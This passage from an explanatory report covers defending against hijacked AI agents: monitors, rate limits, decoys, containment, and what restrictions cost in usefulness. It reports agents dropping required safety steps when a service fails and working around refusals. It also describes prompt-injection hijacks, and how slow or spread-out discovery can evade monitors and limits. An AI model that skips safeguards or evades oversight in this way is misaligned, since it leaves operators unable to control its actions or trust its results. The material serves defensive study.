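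These rates are a poor guide to how well discovery can be detected, because they include Agent-Sentry's later checks as well as its check on the sequence, and because Agent-Sentry ignores calls that only read. Discovery is probably harder to detect, since it looks much like normal debugging. An attacker can also spread the search over several runs so that no single run looks unusual. A monitor that has learned from past work may flag a legitimate task because it is new.

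A monitor built on a language model is itself vulnerable to prompt injections in the records it checks. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise operators to assume that an agent's output may contain attacks on the monitor, to test monitors by attacking them, and to keep agents away from monitoring software and logs.

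The practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host and the network. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out accounts and access tokens. Deployed agents act through accounts and tokens, and the systems they contact keep their own records of each use. AWS's record of requests made under the debugging agent's role would be more trustworthy than anything the agent reports, because the agent doesn't write that record.

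### Limiting the number and rate of calls

Limits on tool calls slow discovery and can trigger an alarm when the agent reaches them. Suppose a company's network has 1,000 internal addresses and the agent has a tool that tests whether an address responds. If the tool is limited to five tests a minute, a hijacked agent would need more than three hours to check every address. With a cap of 20 tests per task, it could check only 2% of them in one task.

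An agent that works slowly can stay under a per-minute limit and still test all 1,000 addresses. A per-task cap prevents this, but if an injected log entry hijacks 50 separate runs, they could together cover every address by each testing different ones. The operator can reduce this risk by setting a shared limit for all agents that use the same role. Without it, agents that pool their findings, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would have a larger combined allowance than any one of them was meant to have.

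Neither limit helps much if one request can return everything, such as a list of hundreds of storage buckets. The operator also has to limit the number of results per request.

Attackers may be easier to detect by their volume of activity for now. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the tools outside attackers use to run their own agents currently favour speed over stealth, and that CISA recommends watching for high-volume bursts of activity. However, a legitimate agent debugging a serious outage can produce the same burst, and a strict limit would then stop it when the company most needs it.

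Attackers can also deliberately use up an organisation's AI quota or trigger its rate limits to lock out legitimate users, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes. Separate limits for each user or task can keep one hijacked run from blocking the rest.

### Planting decoys

In September 2026, CISA published guidance on decoys that concentrates on honeytokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*. Honeytokens are fake files, records or credentials that staff have no reason to touch, so an alert from one is much more likely to be genuine than most alerts. CISA considers them simpler to run than honeypots, which are entire fake systems with deliberate weaknesses. Both kinds of decoy are also called canaries, especially when their only purpose is to raise an alarm.

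The operator of the debugging agent could plant a fake access key in an old settings file and set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to log in with it. An alarm that goes off when someone opens the file would come sooner but be less reliable, because an agent searching a whole folder for an error message may open every file in it. The login alarm could also be false if the key seems relevant to the fault and the agent tests it.

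Decoy tools carry an even greater risk of false alarms. Language models often pick a forbidden tool when it looks like the best one for the task, so a tempting decoy could flag many agents that nobody has hijacked. Its purpose should be clearly unrelated to the agent's job.

A decoy within the agent's permitted area may reveal that the agent is exploring, while one outside that area reveals that a restriction has failed. The October practices use canaries in the second way. For example, the operator could put a dummy server where the debugging agent can reach it only by making the monitoring dashboard forward a request. Any contact from the dashboard would suggest that someone was using the dashboard as a relay.

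Help Net Security's *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (2026) adds some precautions from the guidance. Decoys must not give attackers a way into real systems, so a fake key should carry no permissions. The list of decoys should stay outside the production environment so that an intruder can't read it and avoid them. Each alarm needs a clear response procedure.

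While investigating attacks on a flaw in marimo, a notebook program for writing code, the security company Sysdig planted a decoy file in a vulnerable container. The file contained an instruction for any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, every AI-driven attacker that Sysdig tracked repeated the marker, while a human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and moved on.

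The magazine's report gives neither the number of attackers involved nor a false-alarm rate. Leading models resisted more than nine in ten injections in Gray Swan's competition, so a Sysdig strategist's conclusion that AI "can't help but follow instructions" is too broad. Models may have had less reason to refuse to repeat a marker, because doing so is harmless. A simple alarm on opening the file would have caught both the human attacker and the AI agents. Sysdig tested outside attackers' agents, and a company's own hijacked agent might behave differently.

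A pre-planned attack can avoid every decoy by going straight to its target, and no decoy detects an agent that only reads its own context.

### Stopping the agent in time

An alarm limits the damage only if someone or something acts on it. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. An agent that makes one call every five seconds would make 720 calls in that hour. Attackers can already act well within that time. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic, a security software vendor, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

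Stopping an agent takes three measures, because each one leaves something running:

- Suspending the agent stops new tool calls, but a program it has already started, such as ROME's tunnel, may continue.
- Revoking its credentials stops it, or a thief, from using them elsewhere. Only the service that issued a key can cancel it, so the operator needs a list of every key the agent could have read.
- Isolating its environment cuts off any remaining programs while preserving the evidence. It does not undo messages already sent or tasks already started in other services.

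ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that cutting off one host may not contain a running agent with access to several connected services. The debugging agent's operator could have the credential proxy refuse all the agent's requests at once, then cancel the cloud role's active sessions in case a token has leaked.

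How much of the response to automate depends on how reliable the alarm is. In the earlier example, suspending every run that triggered a well-fitted restriction would stop 8 compromised runs and interrupt 10 ordinary ones. With badly fitted restrictions, it would interrupt about 500 ordinary runs. Automatic suspension therefore suits decoy credentials and rare refusals, while a person should review weaker signals. Attackers could also exploit automatic suspension to disrupt work, by planting text that makes agents access a decoy. The automatic response should therefore start with pausing one task, which is less disruptive than shutting down every agent.

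Fast containment doesn't help if nobody notices the problem. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that one of its models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that it went undetected for 72 days. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, says that the system behind the attack on Hugging Face, also in July 2026, "appears to have been unmonitored".

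### The operator's own agent and an attacker's agent

US guidance from late 2026 treats an organisation's own agent going wrong separately from an attack by someone else's agent. The October practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. Actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, so the definition excludes agents hijacked this way.

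CISA's alert of 30 November covers outside attackers who use agents to break into organisations. It recommends narrower access, monitoring for bursts of activity and unusual outbound traffic, and naming staff authorised to contain an attack. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that the agency wanted tighter access controls and advance authorisation. Deciding before an attack who may shut down a system removes part of the delay that Roth describes.

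| | Own agent exceeds its task | Own agent hijacked | Outside attacker's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the operator shut down? | The agent and its access | The agent and its access | Only the attacker's access |
| What else needs attention? | Similar agents and the failed control | The injected text and other agents that may read it | The way in and any stolen credentials |
| Which guidance applies? | October practices | Neither fits fully, though the October containment steps still work | November alert |

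When an alarm goes off, the operator often can't tell whether someone has hijacked the agent or the agent has overstepped on its own. This doesn't have to delay the response, because the first steps are the same in both cases.

The October practices call for automatically shutting down the affected run, pausing similar agents, revoking any credentials the agent accessed and rebuilding compromised environments. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Investigators need records of refused calls as well as successful ones, since the refusals may show what the agent was looking for.

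Before restarting the agent, the operator should check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. If an injected log entry caused the incident, the operator also has to remove that entry or keep it out of the agent's context, because the agent could read it again on the next run.

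## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

Restrictions on discovery also hinder agents that nobody has hijacked, because legitimate work requires discovery. A coding agent searches a repository before it changes anything. According to GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*, the company's code reviewer originally had tools to list directories, search them and read code. A hijacked agent would use the same tools to explore. A debugging agent may start with one failing application and trace the fault to a service nobody suspected. A research agent follows links that it discovers only as it reads.

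Some agents routinely enumerate tools because they have to discover the ones they need. The agent in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) has too many tools to list in its context, so it describes what it needs to a search function and calls the matching tools through a gateway. Its designers chose this over selecting the tools in advance so that the agent could explore different solutions.

### Tasks whose needs are known in advance

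The cost of a restriction depends mainly on how much the operator can specify before the agent starts.

| What the operator knows beforehand | Example | Effect of narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| The exact resources | Summarise last night's errors from the web shop's log group | Very little, once the permissions are right |
| The kind of resource, but not which one | Find out which of the shop's servers is failing | The agent needs a list, which the operator can limit to the shop's servers |
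| Neither | Trace a fault through services nobody suspected | The agent fails or has to ask for more access |

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) show in *Permission Denied* how to estimate the loss of usefulness before any agent runs. They took the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, each of which has a known solution, and replayed those solutions under a strict security policy. The solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32 it failed, but the researchers could write a different one that complied with the policy. The other seven tasks were impossible under the policy.

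An operator could replay an agent's past successful runs under proposed restrictions. Each failure would show where the agent needs another permission or a different method.

### What a strict policy costs coding agents

Davidovich and colleagues then tested 12 coding agents on all 89 tasks, three times each under three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy also made most of the disk read-only, blocked private network addresses, and limited internet access to the agent's provider and a fixed list of 205 domains used by developers.

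Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strict policy than under the open one. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost. With only three trials per task, small differences between agents mean little.

The replayed solutions predicted well where the losses would fall.

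| Tasks | Success, open policy | Success, strict policy | Cost under the strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose known solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times as high |
| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times as high |

Across these 82 tasks, success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the strict policy. Losing administrator rights therefore seems to account for most of the drop, although the researchers did not test the strict policy's several changes separately.

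The network limits reduced usefulness surprisingly little. The known solutions to 36 tasks needed the internet, and they used 21 domains that were not on the list of 205 permitted ones. Only one task became impossible for that reason alone, because permitted sites offered equivalents for everything else. But 205 domains is a generous list, and a shorter, safer one would probably reduce usefulness more.

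The study provides little evidence about how much limiting what agents can read reduces their usefulness. The strict policy stopped agents from writing to most of the disk but still let them read it. Davidovich and colleagues also measured only the policy's effect on usefulness, not how well it stopped attacks.

Their count of refused actions is a problem for operators who want to use refusals as alarms. A third of the strict-policy trials with complete records included at least one refused action. Even on tasks whose known solution still worked, the figure was 14.4%. These agents were only doing their work, so nearly all of these refusals would have been false alarms. A policy fitted to one agent's job should cause fewer refusals than this general one, but it would have to cause far fewer to reach the 0.1% in the earlier example.

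### Removing a tool or connection that the task needs

The tasks in *Eta Given Delta* (2026) are closer to the debugging agent's work, since they involve working out what a system is doing, mainly from its logs. The researchers gave GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro different sets of MCP servers and ran each model 25 times with each set. Removing the servers for team chat and project planning did not significantly change accuracy. Also removing the log server reduced accuracy to 24% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 20% for Gemini.

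An operator could therefore have removed two of the three servers with almost no loss of usefulness. But it was fairly obvious that these tasks needed logs. It is harder to decide whether to remove a tool that an agent needs in one run out of fifty, and a test with 25 runs would probably not include a run that needs it.

Blocking the network makes an agent less useful if its task is to send something. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested coding agents on tasks such as uploading a status report. In a restrictive sandbox, attacks caused no observed harm, but the agents completed only 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one set of runs and 12 of 24 in another.

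The researchers then added a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent. Uploads worked again, but the same permission also let through attacks that added a secret to a request addressed to the approved service. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file preserved all the legitimate work but missed two attacks that sent the secret value without the rest of its line. The samples were small and the researchers had already explored the tasks, so the exact rates matter less than the difficulty of allowing legitimate requests while blocking attacks.

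### Setting up and maintaining the controls

In their review, Brodt and colleagues rate each class of defence by how much it reduces usability and how much work it takes to deploy and maintain. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Control | Loss of usability | Effort to deploy | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege tool access | Medium | High | Medium |
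| Sandboxing of actions | High | High | Low |
| Fixed plan | Medium | Medium | Low |
| User confirmation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Isolation of sensitive data from the model | Low | Medium | High |
| Decoy data | Low | Low | Low |

A medium loss of usability means extra steps or delays, and a high loss means the system can no longer do some things. Brodt and colleagues conclude that every defence that prevents an attack outright significantly reduces usability.

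That conclusion is too general, because the loss depends on the task and a single rating can't reflect that. The strict policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested, a form of sandboxing, made almost no difference to 50 of the 89 tasks but made seven impossible. The low maintenance rating for sandboxing also seems optimistic if the sandbox has an allowlist, since someone has to update the list whenever the agent needs a new site.

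### Time and attention spent on approvals

An operator can let an agent ask a person for permission instead of blocking an action outright. This keeps unusual work possible, but it interrupts the person and may not provide much protection, because users who face too many prompts tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue).

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. However, reports of failures can't show how often approval prevents harm.

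The evidence that users' attention declines over a session is weaker than the term "fatigue" suggests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes this decline only as a hypothesis for later research. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore grant permanent permissions based on approvals a user gave while tired.

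A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts, because commands inside it can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in internal use of the company's own product, Claude Code. The post doesn't say how many sessions this figure covers, how Anthropic measured the reduction, or whether users paid more attention to the remaining prompts.

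Written rules are another way to reduce permission prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone, including seven that went beyond its task. One group decided on every action. For another, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first wrote rules that each allowed, banned or required approval for a kind of action.

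| Method | Prompts per person | Total time per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| User writes rules beforehand | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

Compared with deciding on every action, using rules spared participants about seven prompts. It saved only 13 seconds once the time to write the rules is included, and that time saving could be due to chance. The rules also blocked fewer excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

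Two of the excessive actions only read data, which is often enough for discovery. The assistant could read private messages, through either user approval or automatic permission, in 19 of 35 sessions with written rules and in 12 of 34 sessions where users decided on every action. The sessions were short and used invented data, so people might be more careful with their own messages, or less careful on a busy day.

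Requesting approval less often works only if the operator firmly settles some access decisions in advance. If a debugging agent never needs the payroll system, the operator should block its access rather than leave the decision to an engineer during an outage.

### When restrictions make agents more useful

A smaller tool set can help a model choose the right tool. GitHub cut the default tools for its Copilot assistant in one code editor from 40 to 13, and reports higher success rates on two coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also introduced new methods for grouping and selecting tools, so the smaller set may not explain all of the improvement.

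Other studies suggest that too many tools can confuse a model, a problem called tool overload. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not consistently help and sometimes reduced accuracy because similar tools crowded out the right one. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy dropped sharply on tasks with many available tools. But those tasks were also harder, so the extra tools may not have caused the drop.

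*ComplexMCP* (2026) is a better test because it varied the number of irrelevant tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did noticeably worse with more than 300 tools to choose from, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 had largely overcome the problem. Tool overload is therefore a weaker reason to restrict current models than it was for older ones, although a long list can still slow an agent down.

The stronger argument is that a firm boundary lets an agent work without supervision. Anthropic favours such boundaries over relying on permission prompts alone, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). Tests by Davidovich and colleagues support the argument for suitable tasks. Their agents ran with nobody available to approve anything. On the 50 tasks whose known solution still worked under the strict policy, the agents succeeded almost as often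 under that policy as under the open one.

### What agents do after a refusal

Agents usually try another way when an operation fails. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still within the intended limit.

Davidovich and colleagues found that agents were similarly persistent. Under the strict policy, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In two tasks they examined closely, they attributed 97% of the change in cost to workarounds, such as building software from source when an agent could not download it. These workarounds were expensive, but they did not break the policy, which still applied to them.

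Persistence is more dangerous if the step that fails is a safeguard. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested seven models on 12 types of task involving files, uploads and databases. Each task required a protective step, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a file before uploading it, or checking access rights before running a query. In some runs the researchers made the protective service fail. They did not inject instructions or change any tools.

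When the injected faults targeted the protective service, agents carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When the faults were injected at random, agents did so in 9 of 247 runs, partly because they encountered the faults less often. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so an operator who checked only the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection much more often when the service could fail repeatedly. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase. Clearer warnings did not reliably help. In 68 runs, agents kept planning unprotected operations after learning from a trustworthy check that the protection was missing.

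The experiments simulated broken services, not policy refusals, so they don't measure how often an agent gets around a denied permission. The faults also don't account for every omission, because agents skipped the required protection in 33.5% of runs even when every service worked. Instructing an agent to perform a safety check is therefore a poor substitute for software that requires the check.

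### Enforcing the safeguard and offering a permitted route

Ma and colleagues propose a system called ARGUS, which keeps the safety conditions outside the agent's plan. It has three parts:

- A record of conditions and evidence. For an upload, the evidence must apply to the current version of the file and to its destination, so changing the file after a scan makes the scan invalid.
- A simulator that tests an alternative plan on copies of the data. It accepts a plan that backs up a file and then edits it, but rejects one that makes the backup after the edit.
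- A gate that checks the conditions again just before each sensitive operation, whichever tool the agent uses.

The researchers tested four models with no enforcement, with a gate that only refused unsafe operations, and with a gate that also gave the agent trusted guidance on how to meet its conditions. All 97 runs that lost their protection had no enforcement. A gate should prevent such losses if every sensitive operation has to pass through it, so the more interesting result is how many tasks the agents could still finish.

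When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with refusals alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed little guidance, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly. Agents had the same recovery tools in every version and rarely used the simulator's approved plans, so most of the benefit probably came from the guidance.

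More informative refusal messages might therefore help agents complete some of the work that restrictions prevent. The agents in the study by Davidovich and colleagues received only ordinary error messages and had to work out the limits themselves. When a debugging agent tries to list every log group, the refusal could direct it to the search tool for the web shop's logs and explain how to request anything else. The message shouldn't name the resources it is withholding, because a hijacked agent would read it too.

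### Ways to lower the cost

Granting access for a single task can reduce the loss of usefulness. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope with the user before they start. When an engineer reports that the web shop is failing, trusted software could give the agent access to the shop's logs and servers and withdraw it when the task ends. The engineer makes one decision instead of answering a series of prompts. This works well unless the fault leads outside the shop's systems, where the agent has no access.

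At that point the agent could ask for temporary access to more data, such as the payment service's logs for an hour. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Codex and GitHub's command-line agent already distinguish one-time approval from permission that lasts a whole session or longer. Keeping the access narrow and short limits the damage from a mistaken approval. But an injected log entry could lead the agent to ask, so the engineer needs to see what prompted the request, as with a proposed repair.

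The system also has to check that the permission is still valid each time the agent uses it. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 operations that relied on outdated permissions, for example ones that had been revoked or had expired. A version of ARGUS that rechecked permissions rejected all of these operations, while a version without the recheck let them all through.

A third option is to give discovery to a separate agent that reads no untrusted material. This agent would see the engineer's request and the company's inventory of services, but no log entries, web pages or customer messages. It could tell the debugging agent that the shop depends on a payment service and two databases, so the debugging agent would never need permission to list what is in the account.

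The next place to look often depends on what the logs contain, but if the debugging agent can send free text to the discovery agent, that text can carry an injection. It would be safer to let the debugging agent send only an identifier from an error message. Ordinary software would then check the identifier against the inventory and return only services connected to the shop. A hijacked agent could still map those services one identifier at a time, and the inventory must exclude descriptions that outsiders can write. This arrangement appears to be untested, and keeping the inventory accurate would take work.

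For most debugging, an operator could combine these methods by starting with a grant for the task, using the discovery agent for connected services, and asking an engineer only about access that neither covers. Checkpoints that let users undo an agent's changes, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends, would make mistakes less harmful. But they can't undo discovery, since an attacker who has a list of servers will still have it after the operator restores the system.

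### Three levels of restriction for the debugging agent

The table below applies these choices to an agent investigating the failing web shop. The middle level is probably the best default, because the agent reads customers' text but sometimes has to follow a fault elsewhere. Narrow access suits routine overnight reports. Broad access is hard to justify for an agent that reads customers' text, even in an outage, unless the operator has first isolated the affected systems.

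A hijacked agent can do harm at every level. Anthropic notes in its documentation that a sandboxed agent with any outbound access can still leak the data it can read. Even at the narrow level, where the agent can communicate only with the model's provider and the engineer, it can mislead the engineer.

| Level | Settings | Work that remains possible | Attack that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
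| Broad | Shell, open network, and permission to list and read the whole cloud account and change the shop | Tracing a fault through any service, installing diagnostic software and testing repairs without waiting | Mapping the account and internal network, stealing what the agent finds, and damaging the shop |
| Scoped to the task | Read-only tools for the shop's logs and servers, an allowlist of necessary services, and temporary expansion with approval | Diagnosing most faults in the shop, and following others elsewhere after a short delay | Exploring the shop's systems, leaking their data through a permitted service that acts as a relay, and requesting access that looks necessary |
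| Narrow | One tool that searches the shop's redacted logs, with no shell and no other network access | Summarising errors and suggesting causes, while an engineer does the rest | Finding whatever the redaction missed, and giving a false diagnosis or recommending a harmful repair |
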